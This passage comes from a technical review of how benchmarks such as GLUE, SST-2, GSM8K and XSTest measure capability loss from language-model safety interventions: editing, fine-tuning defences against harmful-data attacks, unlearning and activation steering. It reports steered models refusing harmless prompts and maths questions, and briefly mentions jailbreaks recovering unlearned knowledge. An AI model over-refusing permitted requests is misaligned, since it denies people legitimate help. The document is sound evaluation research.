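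Mistral's scores fell even more unevenly under PMET. After ten edits, the model had lost almost half its CommonsenseQA score, while the other three scores barely moved. After twenty edits, all four were at zero. This is one run with a fixed seed, and the low CommonsenseQA score after ten edits could be a mistake. If it is right, someone checking only MMLU at that point would have had no warning of the collapse.

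The results with RECT support the same conclusion. RECT helped the edited models keep their performance on summarization and question answering, but it helped less with sentiment analysis (SST-2). The GLUE task was therefore sometimes the more sensitive one, so it isn't safe to assume that GLUE scores always fall late or always fall early.

### From collapse to smaller losses

GLUE tasks detect collapse reliably as long as the model has to write its answers. A fall from 70% to zero on RTE is too large to be chance, even with 277 items. This is useful for safety research because a broken model can look safer. Li and colleagues found that after 100 edits, many of their edited models scored better on TruthfulQA and on ToxiGen, a test of recognising toxic statements. They suspect the scores rose because the edits had destroyed so much of the models' knowledge.

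Smaller losses are much harder to see. Llama 2's MMLU score fell by 1.7 points after 20 ROME edits. MMLU has about 14,000 questions, so this is probably real damage, but a loss of that size on RTE would be indistinguishable from noise. Papers that plot GLUE scores over thousands of edits are designed to show when a model breaks, and a curve could easily look flat on such a plot despite a loss of two or three points.

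Most safety interventions fall in this less visible range. SEDATE, the neuron intervention in section one, used MNLI as one of five checks. Such a check is worth running because the KN result shows that changing a few neurons can destroy a model. But steady MNLI accuracy mainly rules out damage that severe.

Removing knowledge may carry a risk that replacing facts doesn't. When an editor inserts thousands of different facts, the small corrections that also affect unrelated inputs point in many directions and partly cancel out. If the editor replaced every unwanted fact with the same refusal, the corrections would be much more alike and might push unrelated inputs towards that refusal too. This follows from the formula for a single edit, but none of these experiments tested it. GLUE tasks could reveal the problem if the model wrote its answers, but scoring by label probabilities would probably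 miss it, as in the refusal example in section four.

Li and colleagues tested models with 160 million to 12 billion parameters and found that larger ones lost their abilities more slowly under ROME, but size made no clear difference under MEMIT. The number of edits that breaks an 8-billion-parameter model therefore doesn't reliably predict how many a much larger one could withstand.

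## What does SST-2 accuracy show when the model is also trained on SST-2?

Researchers usually test an edited model without training it any further. In research on harmful fine-tuning, however, they fine-tune the model on SST-2, as a customer might, and then report its accuracy on SST-2. This accuracy shows whether the model can still learn the customer's task, but not whether it has kept its general ability.

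### The customer, the provider and two scores

The experiments imitate the fine-tuning services described in section one. The provider starts with an *aligned* model, one that has already learned to refuse harmful requests. Most of the customer's training examples come from an ordinary task such as SST-2, but some pair a harmful request with an answer that complies.

By default, *SafeGrad* (Yi, Li and colleagues, 2025) uses 1,000 customer examples, including 100 harmful ones. Like most papers in this area, it reports two scores for each fine-tuned model.

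- The *harmful score* is the share of the model's replies to harmful test requests that an automated judge flags as unsafe. Some papers call it the attack success rate.
- *Fine-tuning accuracy* is the model's accuracy on held-out items from the customer's task. For SST-2, these are the 872 validation sentences.

Without a defence, Gemma 3 4B, a small open model from Google, had a harmful score of 51.0% and an SST-2 accuracy of 94.15%. With SafeGrad, theScores were 3.9% and 93.58%, so the defence prevented most of the harm, and the model classified only five fewer sentences correctly. In each case, both scores come from the same finished model, which is an improvement on the debiasing experiments in section six, where the bias and GLUE scores came from models with different weights.

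Defences have to limit what the model learns from the customer's data, and they do it in different ways. SafeGrad calculates two directions in which to change the weights, $u$, which improves the customer's task, and $s$, which improves safety. When the two conflict, it replaces $u$ with a version that leaves out the conflicting part:

$$u' = u - \frac{u \cdot s}{s \cdot s}\, s$$

*Antibody* instead gives each of the customer's examples a weight. The weight is low if the model assigns a much higher probability to a standard refusal than to the customer's answer, which is typical of harmful requests. *A Guardrail for Safety Preservation* (Zhang, Yang and colleagues, 2025) presents GuardSpace, which allows only changes to the model's own weights that leave its activations on a sample of harmful prompts unchanged.

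Any of these methods could also block legitimate learning. Fine-tuning accuracy is there to detect that.

### Learning a task and keeping an ability

In experiments by Zhang and colleagues, Llama 2 7B Chat scored 28.9% on SST-2 before fine-tuning and 94.5% after fine-tuning without a defence. Random guessing would score about 50%, so before fine-tuning the model must often have written something that the scoring program did not count as a correct label. Fine-tuning taught it the task, and probably also how to phrase the answer, so the higher score does not mean that its English improved by as much.

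A defended model that reaches 94% has learned the same things but may have lost other abilities. In principle, a model could do very well on SST-2 while answering every prompt with "positive" or "negative", which would make it useless for anything else.

Unlike an ordinary utility check, the comparison is also usually between two fine-tuned models, one with a defence and one without. It therefore doesn't reveal damage that fine-tuning does to both.

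This seems to have happened when Zhang and colleagues fine-tuned Gemma 2 9B on GSM8K, a set of grade-school maths problems. The original model solved 77.2% of the problems. After fine-tuning, it solved 69.8% without a defence and 70.2% with GuardSpace. The GuardSpace version therefore did slightly better than the undefended one, but seven points worse than the original. The original also had a lower harmful score than any of the fine-tuned versions, so this customer would have done better not to fine-tune.

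Earlier work on privacy used the same kind of measure. In *Differentially Private Fine-tuning of Language Models* (2021), Da Yu and colleagues fine-tuned models on SST-2, QNLI, QQP and MNLI. *Differential privacy* limits how much anyone can learn from a model about any single training example, typically by adding random noise to the weight updates. The noise makes a task harder to learn, so accuracy on that task is a sensible way to measure the loss in performance, but it is weak evidence about the model's other abilities.

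### SafeGene on five models

*SafeGene* (Wang, Kou and colleagues, 2026) addresses a different problem. In its setting, customers submit 9,000 ordinary task examples and no deliberately harmful ones, yet fine-tuning on them still makes the models answer more harmful requests. SafeGene repairs such a model afterwards with an *adapter*, a small set of extra weights.

1. The researchers take an aligned model and damage the safety of a copy by training it on 320 harmful examples.
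2. They train an adapter that makes the damaged copy behave like the original again.
3. They keep the adapter in the 70% of layers where activations are strongest on harmful prompts relative to harmless ones.
4. They attach it to a model that a customer has fine-tuned, and multiply its effect in each layer $\ell$ by a number $\alpha_\ell$. They adjust only these numbers, using 64 harmful examples and 64 from the customer's own task.

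The same adapter works for any task within a model family. Wang and colleagues tried it on five models and four tasks: SST-2, MNLI, AG News (sorting news articles by topic) and BoolQ (answering yes-or-no questions about a passage). On average, fine-tuning raised the attack success rate from 32.2% to 39.9%, and SafeGene lowered it to 28.4%. Mean accuracy went from 90.06% to 90.12%.

The SST-2 results are below. The last column is the change in attack success rate, averaged over three sets of harmful requests.

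| Model | Fine-tuned | With SafeGene | Change in accuracy | Sentences out of 872 | Change in attack success |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 95.87 | 96.56 | +0.69 | +6 | −14.25 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 95.53 | 95.30 | −0.23 | −2 | −22.84 |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 95.53 | 95.07 | −0.46 | −4 | −14.44 |
| GLM-4-9B | 95.53 | 94.61 | −0.92 | −8 | −11.54 |
| Llama 3 8B | 95.87 | 95.76 | −0.11 | −1 | −3.31 |

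None of these changes in accuracy is good evidence of damage or improvement. A net loss of eight sentences would be statistically significant in a paired test only if no more than 12 answers had changed in total, and the paper does not report how many changed.

We can learn more about SST-2 than about SafeGene from the fine-tuned models' scores. The five models have between 1.5 and 9 billion parameters, yet the numbers of sentences they classify correctly differ by at most three. Replacing Qwen2.5-7B with the 1.5-billion-parameter version would lower accuracy by only 0.34 points on SST-2, compared with 4.3 on MNLI and 7.7 on BoolQ. SST-2 accuracy barely changes when a model is replaced by one with less than a quarter of its parameters, so it is unlikely to reveal the side effects of a safety adapter.

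### Two odd results

GLM-4-9B, an open model from the Chinese company Zhipu AI, has two results that are hard to believe. SafeGene raised its accuracy on AG News by 5.92 points, from 89.76% to 95.68%, or about 450 more of the 7,600 test articles classified correctly. On the other four models, AG News accuracy changed by between -1.21 and +0.16 points. There is no obvious reason why an adapter trained to restore refusals would improve one model's news classification.

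Perhaps fine-tuning had left GLM-4-9B writing some labels in a form the scoring program missed, and the 64 AG News examples corrected this. But that would not easily explain why its final score was more than four points above any other model's.

GLM-4-9B also scored 99.63% on BoolQ before SafeGene and 99.36% after it. The other fine-tuned models scored between 80% and 89%. A score of 99.63% means about 12 mistakes in 3,270 questions, fewer than one would expect if any questions were ambiguous or mislabeled. The model may have seen the test answers during training, or there may have been a scoring error. Wang and colleagues don't discuss either possibility.

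The AG News result matters for the paper's main claim about utility. Without it, accuracy falls by an average of 0.25 points across the remaining 19 comparisons, instead of rising by 0.06 across all 20. Accuracy fell in 13 of the 20 comparisons, including all four for Llama 3 8B. The losses are still small, so SafeGene probably lets customers keep most of what they trained for, but it is less clear that it does so without reducing accuracy at all.

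Wang and colleagues tested each fine-tuned model only on the task it had just learned. They advise users of the method to check for over-refusal but report no such check themselves.

### Which task reveals the cost of a defence?

Several papers fine-tune the same model on SST-2 and, separately, on GSM8K, so the two can be compared as tests. One of these, not yet described, is *Safety-Aligned Weights Are Not Enough* (Ham, Choi and colleagues, 2025), which ran seven earlier defences on Llama 3 8B. The table gives the lowest and highest accuracy among the defences in each paper.

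| Source | Model | Defences | SST-2 | Gap | GSM8K | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zhang and colleagues | Llama 2 7B Chat | 7 | 89.2–96.9 | 7.7 | 19.3–28.0 | 8.7 |
| Yi and colleagues | Gemma 3 4B | 5 | 93.4–94.2 | 0.8 | 56.2–66.2 | 10.0 |
| *Antibody* | Llama 2 7B | 4 | 91.7–93.6 | 1.8 | 9.2–16.3 | 7.0 |
| Ham and colleagues | Llama 3 8B | 7 | 87.8–93.4 | 5.6 | 16.7–47.0 | 30.3 |

(In the second row, Yi and colleagues also give one SST-2 average as 94.54, which would widen the gap to 1.2 points. The five results behind that average give 94.22.)

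The gap was wider on GSM8K in all four papers, and much wider in three. Some defences improve accuracy, so a wide gap doesn't always mean that a defence lowered it. In the *Antibody* experiments, for example, most of the GSM8K gap comes from two defences that scored higher than the undefended model.

In experiments by Ham and colleagues, two defences lowered accuracy much more on GSM8K than on SST-2. Llama 3 8B scored 93.3% on SST-2 and 41.2% on GSM8K after fine-tuning without a defence. Vaccine, which disturbs the model's internal representations during safety training so that harmful data will shift them less later, reduced these scores to 89.4% and 23.2%. LDIFS, which penalises shifts in the representations during fine-tuning, reduced them to 87.8% and 16.7%. With LDIFS, the model solved fewer than half as many GSM8K problems as it did without a defence, a loss that the 5.5-point drop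 on SST-2 would not reveal.

GSM8K has the advantage that scores are far from the ceiling and can move in either direction. It also requires several steps of written reasoning, which a model can't learn from scratch in about a thousand examples. The model has to use an ability it already has, so accuracy after fine-tuning partly measures whether that ability survived.

SST-2 accuracy can change little even after a large change to the SafeGrad defence. Yi and colleagues varied the weight SafeGrad gives to safety over the customer's task. When they made this weight 200 times as large, SST-2 accuracy fell from 93.92% to 92.78%, a difference of ten sentences. They did not repeat the experiment on GSM8K, so the true loss in performance could be equally small or much larger.

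### When SST-2 was the more sensitive test

The results from Zhang and colleagues are less favourable to GSM8K. The two gaps in their experiments are almost equal, and one defence, Safe LoRA, lowered accuracy by 5.3 points on SST-2 but by only 0.2 on GSM8K. Safe LoRA adjusts the weight changes after fine-tuning so that they stay close to directions associated with safety.

Ham and colleagues report a more extreme case with Antidote, which is applied after fine-tuning and removes weights linked to harmful behaviour. When they also filtered harmful examples out of the customer's data, the model's SST-2 accuracy fell from 93.1% to 81.5%, while its GSM8K accuracy fell only from 47.0% to 46.1%. They don't explain why SST-2 accuracy fell so much more. The SST-2 drop is far too large to be sampling error, and testing on GSM8K alone would not have revealed it.

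The same defence can also lower SST-2 accuracy in one paper but not in another. In the SafeGene experiments, Qwen2.5-7B scored 96.67% on SST-2 with Safe LoRA, slightly more than the 95.87% it scored without a defence. Those experiments used a different model and nine times as many training examples, none of them deliberately harmful. A defence's SST-2 score in one training set-up is therefore not a reliable guide to its score in another.

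### When a broken reply counts as a harmful one

The harmful score has a related weakness. *Safety Measurements for Fine-tuned LLMs Should be Grounded in Capability* (Vishnubhotla et al., 2026) argues that researchers should judge a fine-tuned model's safety against a stated goal for what the model should be able to do. Otherwise they may mistake a loss of ability for a loss of safety.

The evidence includes models fine-tuned on ARC and BoolQ, which have one-letter or one-word answers. Some versions overfitted so badly that they answered safety questions the same way. LlamaGuard, a widely used automated judge from Meta, labelled many of these meaningless replies unsafe. Across the versions of one small Qwen model, the average harmful score rose with perplexity.

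Training on SST-2 also teaches a model to answer in one word, so it could cause the same problem. A defence might then lower the harmful score partly by making the model write whole sentences again, without making it any less likely to comply with harmful requests. This is less likely when the customer's data contains harmful examples with full answers. The sample replies that Yi and colleagues print from their undefended model are coherent and clearly harmful.

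The choice of judge can affect the measured attack rate more than the quality of the replies does. Wang and colleagues rechecked Qwen2.5-7B with a second judge on 2,400 replies. It counted 80 successful attacks after fine-tuning, or 3.3%, while the main judge's rate was about 43%. The second judge received only the reply and not the request, so it could easily have missed a harmful "yes". But the two judges disagreed about as much over the original model, so one-word replies can't be the main reason for the gap. Both judges found that SafeGene reduced successful attacks, but they differed widely on how dangerous the model was beforehand.

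*When Are Sparse Feature Interventions Actually Localized?* (2026) guards against such errors by counting a reply as harmful only if the judge calls it unsafe and the text is coherent. It also uses a second judge to check whether the reply carries out the harmful request. This removes false alarms, but it gives a perfect safety score to a model that writes only nonsense. A separate utility test is needed to detect such a model, and SST-2 might miss it if the model writes nonsense on everything except film reviews.

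How much this matters depends partly on the customer's goal. If the customer only wants a program that sorts reviews, one-word replies to other questions may be acceptable, and SST-2 accuracy measures most of what the program has to do. It measures very little of what an assistant has to do when sorting reviews is just one of its tasks.

### The case for SST-2

SST-2 is a realistic example of what customers ask for. Businesses want to know whether reviews are favourable, and fine-tuning a model on a thousand labelled examples is a plausible way to find out. A provider needs to know whether its defence would spoil that product. Accuracy after fine-tuning measures this directly, and the test takes little compute.

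SST-2 accuracy is also a useful control. A provider could keep a model safe by blocking all learning, and this would look like a success if only the harmful score were reported. With Llama 2 7B Chat, SST-2 would reveal the problem, because accuracy would stay at 28.9%. GSM8K can be a worse control. With Gemma 2 9B, blocking all learning would have given the best GSM8K accuracy of any method that Zhang and colleagues tested. SST-2 is therefore a good test of whether a model has learned something, provided that the paper also reports the score before fine-tuning.

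Testing for lost ability requires a task that the model did not train on. Wang and colleagues already had the BoolQ test questions and models fine-tuned on SST-2. They could have tested those models on BoolQ, with and without the adapter, and this would have required no further training.

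## Which kinds of damage do these tasks miss, and which tests find them?

In a GLUE task, the model reads a short English text and gives only a label, so GLUE can miss when a model gets worse at using other languages, writing long answers or recalling facts, or refuses to answer more often. Experiments from 2026 have measured several of these losses. The results below include no GLUE scores, so the effect on GLUE has to be inferred, usually from another English test of the same model.

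### Other languages

In *Multilingual Safety Alignment via Self-Distillation*, Qin, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained four open models to refuse harmful requests in many languages. One approach was ordinary supervised training, in which the model imitates safe replies written by GPT-4o. The training requests were in English, Chinese, Arabic and Bengali.

The table shows how this affected Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. MMMLU is a translation of MMLU, and MGSM is a set of 250 GSM8K maths problems in 11 languages.

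| Language | In the safety training | MMMLU before | MMMLU after | MGSM before | MGSM after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | Yes | 73.71 | 71.60 | 90.0 | 91.2 |
| Chinese | Yes | 67.34 | 60.05 | 81.2 | 81.2 |
| Arabic | Yes | 52.65 | 36.80 | – | – |
| Bengali | Yes | 46.24 | 42.57 | 66.4 | 29.2 |
| German | No | 62.56 | 55.49 | 87.6 | 76.0 |
| Japanese | No | 62.56 | 35.59 | 73.2 | 67.6 |
| Thai | No | – | – | 76.8 | 25.2 |

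In English, the model lost two points on the exam and gained slightly in maths, but its maths score in Thai fell by two thirds. With Qwen3-8B, the English exam score rose slightly, from 74.36 to 75.79, while the Swahili score fell from 42.72 to 28.76. GLUE is entirely in English, so it would probably have missed both losses.

Some of the damage may be to how the model answers. Its Japanese score fell by 27 points on the exam but by less than six in maths, so it could evidently still read Japanese. The unmodified Qwen2.5 scored only 27.2 on the French maths problems, compared with 76.4 on the Spanish ones, which looks more like a problem with extracting the answers than with French.

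Qin and colleagues avoid this loss with a method that uses the model as its own teacher. The teacher copy is given a harmful request in both English and another language, such as Bengali, with instructions to reason in English first. The student copy is given only the Bengali and is trained to match the teacher's word probabilities. In the version that trains on the student's own replies, Qwen2.5 scored 62.01 on the Japanese exam, almost the same as before. Harmful requests also succeeded less often on one multilingual test, 5.94% of the time compared with 15.59% for the model with supervised training.

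MGSM is a reasonable check for the languages that a model's users write in, but it has only 250 problems per language. If 10% of the answers change, it can rule out only losses of about five points or more. The nearest multilingual equivalent to GLUE is XNLI, which has thousands of entailment items in each of 15 languages.

### Reasoning in several steps

In *Chain of Risk*, Li, Hou and colleagues (2026) steered three small reasoning models, which write out their working before they answer. The researchers drew up 20 safety principles, such as preventing physical harm and protecting privacy, and for each one found the direction that separates the model's activations on safe and unsafe examples. The method pushes the activations towards safety only for principles on which the current prompt looks closer to the unsafe examples.

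| Model | GSM8K | BBH | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Qwen-1.5B | 74.5 → 75.2 | 53.6 → 38.4 | 37.6 → 35.1 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Qwen-7B | 73.4 → 77.0 | 94.4 → 90.4 | 55.5 → 50.6 |
| MiMo-7B-RL-Zero | 70.7 → 57.4 | 88.8 → 84.4 | 29.5 → 21.3 |

The smallest model lost 15 points on BBH, the set of difficult reasoning tasks from section seven, but its GSM8K score alone would have suggested that it was undamaged. MiMo lost more on GSM8K than on BBH. Neither test can replace the other, and a task like RTE, which takes one or two inferences at most, is an even weaker substitute for either.

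The BBH scores are all multiples of 0.4, which suggests the test had 250 questions. If so, the smallest model answered 38 fewer questions correctly, a loss too large to be chance even if all its answers had changed. The other two models answered 10 and 11 fewer correctly, and neither loss would be significant if 40 or more of each model's answers changed.

Li and colleagues report that the 7-billion-parameter DeepSeek model retained 97.7% of its average accuracy. That average understates how much the model changed, because it combines a gain of 3.6 points on GSM8K with losses of 4.0 and 4.9 points on the other two tests. I would report the three scores separately.

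### Refusing harmless requests

XSTest, the over-refusal test from section one, has 250 harmless prompts, similar to "How do I kill the weeds in my driveway?" (an invented example). The score is the share of these prompts that the model answers.

In *ALTSTEER*, Kwon, Lim and colleagues (2026) used it to compare steering methods that decide from the model's activations when to intervene. SafeSwitch and CAST push the model towards refusal when a prompt looks harmful, and AdaSteer varies the strength of the push. Their own method, ALTSTEER, starts with a refusal and gradually steers the rest of the reply towards an explanation and a safe alternative.

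| Model | Method | XSTest | AlpacaEval win rate | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | None | 93.6 | 50.0 | 74.6 |
| | SafeSwitch | 78.8 | 48.0 | 73.8 |
| | CAST | 87.6 | 37.8 | 0.4 |
| | AdaSteer | 94.4 | 50.0 | 71.8 |
| | ALTSTEER | 93.6 | 50.0 | 74.3 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | None | 96.8 | 50.0 | 82.9 |
| | SafeSwitch | 74.4 | 48.5 | 82.1 |
| | CAST | 93.2 | 47.9 | 1.1 |
| | AdaSteer | 90.4 | 48.4 | 7.4 |
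| | ALTSTEER | 95.2 | 51.1 | 83.2 |

With SafeSwitch, Llama declined 37 more of the 250 harmless prompts and Qwen declined 56 more, while their maths scores fell by less than a point. A GLUE check might have caught some of these extra refusals if the models wrote their answers, because RTE contains news about violence. SST-2 and QQP contain much less text that resembles a dangerous request.

With CAST, Llama went from solving three quarters of the maths problems to solving almost none. Kwon and colleagues found that CAST's trigger fires on many harmless maths questions, so the model was probably being steered towards refusal rather than losing its ability to do arithmetic. Section five suggested that film reviews and Quora questions would rarely trigger this steering, but few people would have expected grade-school maths to trigger it either. This is a modest reason to run GLUE tasks on a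 steered model, as one of several kinds of harmless text.

A model that never refuses anything scores 100% on XSTest, so a researcher has to report its XSTest score together with its refusal rate on harmful prompts.

### Following instructions

AlpacaEval uses a judge model to compare replies to open-ended instructions. The unmodified models in the table above have a win rate of exactly 50, presumably because their own replies were the reference. CAST lowered Llama's win rate to 37.8.

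However, AlpacaEval can miss the loss of nearly all of a model's ability at one kind of task. With AdaSteer, Qwen's win rate fell by only 1.6 points, while its accuracy on GSM8K, a test of grade-school math, fell from 82.9% to 7.4%.

A win rate measures which reply a judge prefers, and the judge may prefer a well-written reply that ignores part of the request. IFEval, a test from Google, is stricter because it gives instructions that a program can verify, such as a minimum number of words or a ban on commas. GLUE can detect a failure to follow instructions only when the model no longer writes a valid label.

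### Writing fluent text

In *Projecting Out the Malice*, Duan, Yin and colleagues (2026) reduced offensive output with GLOSS, a method that finds directions in a model's activations associated with toxic language and removes them from its weights. Their results for Qwen3-14B include three measures of language quality.

| Method | Toxicity | Perplexity | Fluency | Consistency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
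| None | 0.469 | 9.67 | 5.586 | 0.486 |
| Supervised safety training | 0.416 | 9.53 | 5.199 | 0.442 |
| DPO (preference training) | 0.292 | 9.92 | 5.348 | 0.432 |
| ProFS | 0.227 | 10.75 | 4.719 | 0.362 |
| GLOSS | 0.214 | 10.14 | 5.423 | 0.378 |

Lower is better for toxicity and perplexity, and higher is better for the other two. ProFS also removes toxic directions, but finds them separately in each layer.

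After supervised safety training, the model predicted existing text slightly better than before, yet its fluency score fell. These results are compatible because perplexity measures how well the model predicts text that somebody else wrote, so each prediction follows sensible text. When the model writes for itself, each poor choice becomes part of the text it continues. Perplexity takes little compute to measure and can still warn of collapse, but it can miss milder damage to a model's writing.

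Research on model editing often measures fluency and consistency. Fluency here usually means the variety of word pairs and triples in the generated text, and consistency means how closely the text's vocabulary matches that of a reference text on the same subject. This fluency score is low for repetitive text but high for random words.

Duan and colleagues conclude that GLOSS preserves a model's capabilities better than competing methods do. On Qwen3-14B this is true of fluency, but GLOSS lowered consistency by 0.108, more than twice as much as supervised training did. Supervised training, however, reduced toxicity far less.

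Removing the toxic directions from Qwen3-8B raised its perplexity from 10.60 to 11.38. As a control, removing the same number of random directions raised it to 13.83 without making the model less toxic. Few utility checks include such a control, which separates the effect of removing these particular directions from the effect of removing any directions at all.

GLUE tasks need at most a few words of output, so they can't reveal that a model's second paragraph repeats its first.

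### Knowledge close to what was removed

Unlearning puts the facts closest to what the model is meant to forget at the greatest risk of damage. In *Rethinking Machine Unlearning for Large Language Models*, Liu, Yao and colleagues (2024) use the term "unlearning scope" for what the model should forget, and say it should answer as before on everything outside that scope. They point out that the boundary is often hard to draw because some facts imply others, and that there are "hard" examples on both sides of it.

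If a model has been changed to remove knowledge about making viruses more dangerous, "What is the capital of Peru?" is an easy question outside the scope of the removal. "Why does a weakened virus still provoke immunity?" is a hard one, because a good answer draws on much of the same biology.

Many early studies tested only abilities that were easy to preserve. According to Liu and colleagues' summary of the field, a 2022 study that removed private information and a 2023 study that removed the content of the Harry Potter books both checked utility with language-understanding tasks. Such tasks would hardly have shown whether the second model had also forgotten other children's fantasy novels. GLUE has the same limitation because each item supplies the relevant text. A model can judge whether a sentence answers a question about measles without knowing anything about measles.

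TOFU, a benchmark from 2024, better tests the boundary between what a model should forget and what it should keep. It trains models on biographies of invented writers, has them unlearn some of these writers, and then tests them on the remaining writers and on general facts. Liu and colleagues cite TOFU and WMDP, a benchmark of hazardous knowledge, as evidence that some methods separate closely related knowledge poorly. That evidence is now two years old, and newer methods may do better.

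In one of their own examples, a model that has unlearned a fictitious geology author from Karachi correctly withholds the name, but its reply ends with the stray word "sierpina". This is a small loss of another kind, and it would not show up in a GLUE score.

### Using tools and finishing long tasks

The experiments above don't test tool use or long tasks, although people increasingly use language models for both. Small losses could matter more in long tasks because errors accumulate. If a model gets each step right independently with probability $p$, and one mistake makes the task fail, it completes a task of $n$ steps with probability $p^n$. A one-point loss would be too small to detect on RTE, but over 50 steps, lowering $p$ from 0.99 to 0.98 cuts the success rate from 61% to 36%.

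Real agents can notice and correct some of their mistakes, so the formula probably overstates the effect. An intervention might also damage this ability, which GLUE can't test because its items are independent. Suitable tests include the Berkeley Function-Calling Leaderboard, which checks whether a model calls the right function with the right arguments, and τ-bench, in which the model deals with a simulated customer while using a company's software. τ-bench is closer to real work, but it is much slower to run and has so few tasks that its scores are noisy.

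### Utility and the safety gain are separate questions

Perfect utility scores don't show that the model became safer or will stay safer. Liu and colleagues cite several studies in which researchers recovered supposedly unlearned information by training the model a little further or by using jailbreaks, which are prompts meant to get around a model's safety training. Utility checks can't detect this weakness, and an intervention that merely hides the hazardous knowledge may even score better on them than one that removes it, because it changes the model less.

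ALTSTEER had the best utility record of the four steering methods, partly because its trigger was set to fire less readily. On Llama 3.1, the trigger fired on 76.5% of harmful prompts. Kwon and colleagues chose it over a version that fired on 88.8% because it raised fewer false alarms on harmless prompts.

The alternatives it offers are not always safe either. On harmful prompts, the share of Llama's replies that offered a safe alternative rose from 22.4% to 61.1%, as intended, but the share that offered an unsafe one also rose, from about 2% to 13.5%. Kwon and colleagues report this increase, but a reader who looked only at XSTest, AlpacaEval and GSM8K would miss it. Comparing methods at the same safety effect, as section five recommends, would help if the safety measure counts unsafe alternatives.

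### Losses and tests side by side

| Kind of loss | Could GLUE detect it? | A suitable test | That test's weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Other languages | Only if English suffers too | MGSM or XNLI in the users' languages | MGSM is small, and scores depend on reading the answer correctly |
| Multi-step reasoning | Unlikely | GSM8K and BBH together | Both have been public for years, so models may have trained on them |
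| Over-refusal | Sometimes, with written answers | XSTest | A model that never refuses scores 100% |
| Instruction following | Only if the model stops writing labels | IFEval and AlpacaEval | IFEval ignores the quality of the reply, and AlpacaEval depends on a judge |
| Fluency of long text | Only collapse | Comparison of long replies, plus a measure of repetition | Judges err, and random words count as varied |
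| Knowledge near what was removed | No, because the items supply the facts | Expert-written questions on neighbouring topics | Few items, and the boundary is a matter of opinion |
| Tool use and long tasks | Only collapse | Function-calling tests and τ-bench | Slow or narrow, and often noisy |

### What the alternatives cost

Many of these tests depend on a judge model, and different judge models can give different verdicts. Qin and colleagues used three (GPT-4o, GPT-5.5 and GLM-5.2) to assess 280,000 replies to harmful requests. All three gave the same verdict on 85% of the replies. The choice of judge also affected the measured size of a safety gain. For one version of Llama 3 8B, the failure rate was 6.4% with GPT-4o as the judge, 3.7% with GLM-5.2 and 1.4% with GPT-5.5. Qin and colleagues' method reduced harmful replies under all three judges, but which of its two versions scored better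 depended on the judge.

Human annotators also disagree with each other. Li and colleagues asked three annotators to score 80 samples from 1 to 5 on each of 20 safety principles. Two annotators gave the same score 81% of the time for reasoning and 84% for final answers. A judge model and a person agreed 85% of the time for reasoning and 87% for final answers. Most replies break few of the principles, so many of these matches are probably easy cases where both scores were 1. Even so, the judges seem about as reliable as a single human annotator on this task.

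Section eight described broken replies that a judge counted as harmful. Li and colleagues warn that a judge may also count broken replies as safe, because they contain nothing harmful. In another of their experiments, the steering setting that appeared to reduce unsafe replies most on the 7-billion-parameter model produced repetitive or off-topic text, and they rejected it after reading the output. Qin and colleagues instead count meaningless replies as failures, so one version of Qwen3-8B had an "attack success rate" of 63.81% in Swahili, although only 6.67% of its replies were unsafe. Reporting meaningless replies separately would avoid both problems.

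MMLU needs no judge, but like GLUE it makes the model pick from fixed answers, and its questions may have appeared in the model's training data. It can also exaggerate damage. After a form of preference training called rDPO, Llama 3 8B's average on the translated MMLU fell from 48.17% to 22.86%, lower than guessing would give. Its average on maths problems in 11 languages fell only from 56.04% to 51.89%. The model hadn't lost its languages, since it could still solve those problems. It had probably just stopped giving its MMLU answers in the expected form.

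### Example: unlearning hazardous biology

Suppose a developer wants an 8-billion-parameter chat model to forget how to make pathogens more dangerous but still help biology students and everyone else. The following checks are close to the minimum. The developer should run them on both the original and the altered model, and decide beforehand how large a loss on each check is acceptable.

1. **Whether the knowledge is gone.** WMDP has four-option questions on biosecurity, so complete forgetting would bring the score down to about 25%. The developer should also ask for written answers, repeat some questions in other languages, try known jailbreaks, and test the model again after a little further training on biology texts. This measures the safety gain and not utility.
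2. **Neighbouring biology.** The four MMLU subjects of virology, medical genetics, college biology and high-school biology have 720 questions between them, enough to rule out a loss of about three points if 10% of the answers change. The overall MMLU score is no substitute. A 20-point loss in virology alone would lower it by only about a quarter of a point. A biologist should add some open questions close to the boundary, about vaccines or infection control for example.
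3. **Over-refusal.** XSTest covers general topics, so it needs perhaps 100 extra prompts such as "How do I grow yoghurt bacteria at home?"
4. **Reasoning.** GSM8K and BBH, with written working.
5. **Ordinary chat.** A judge compares the two models' replies to 200 varied requests, seeing each pair in both orders, and someone reads at least 50 of the pairs. With 200 requests the win rate has a margin of about seven points, so this can find only fairly large losses.
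6. **Other languages.** MGSM in the two or three languages that users write in most.

If the model will use tools, the developer should add a function-calling test.

One advantage GLUE adds to these tests is speed. Unlearning methods have settings that control how strongly they act, and a developer may try dozens of combinations. Having the model write answers to RTE and QNLI questions under each combination would quickly eliminate the settings that break it, before anyone pays a judge or a biologist.

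QNLI also helps in interpreting a fall in the biology scores, because it supplies the facts, while the biology questions require the model to recall them. If the biology scores fall by ten points and QNLI stays within a point of its old value, the model can probably still read as well as before and has forgotten too much biology, so the developer should narrow the material to be unlearned. If both fall, the damage is more general, so a gentler setting is the better remedy. Scoring QNLI by label probabilities as well as by written answers would distinguish a third case, in which the written score falls because the model has started to refuse.
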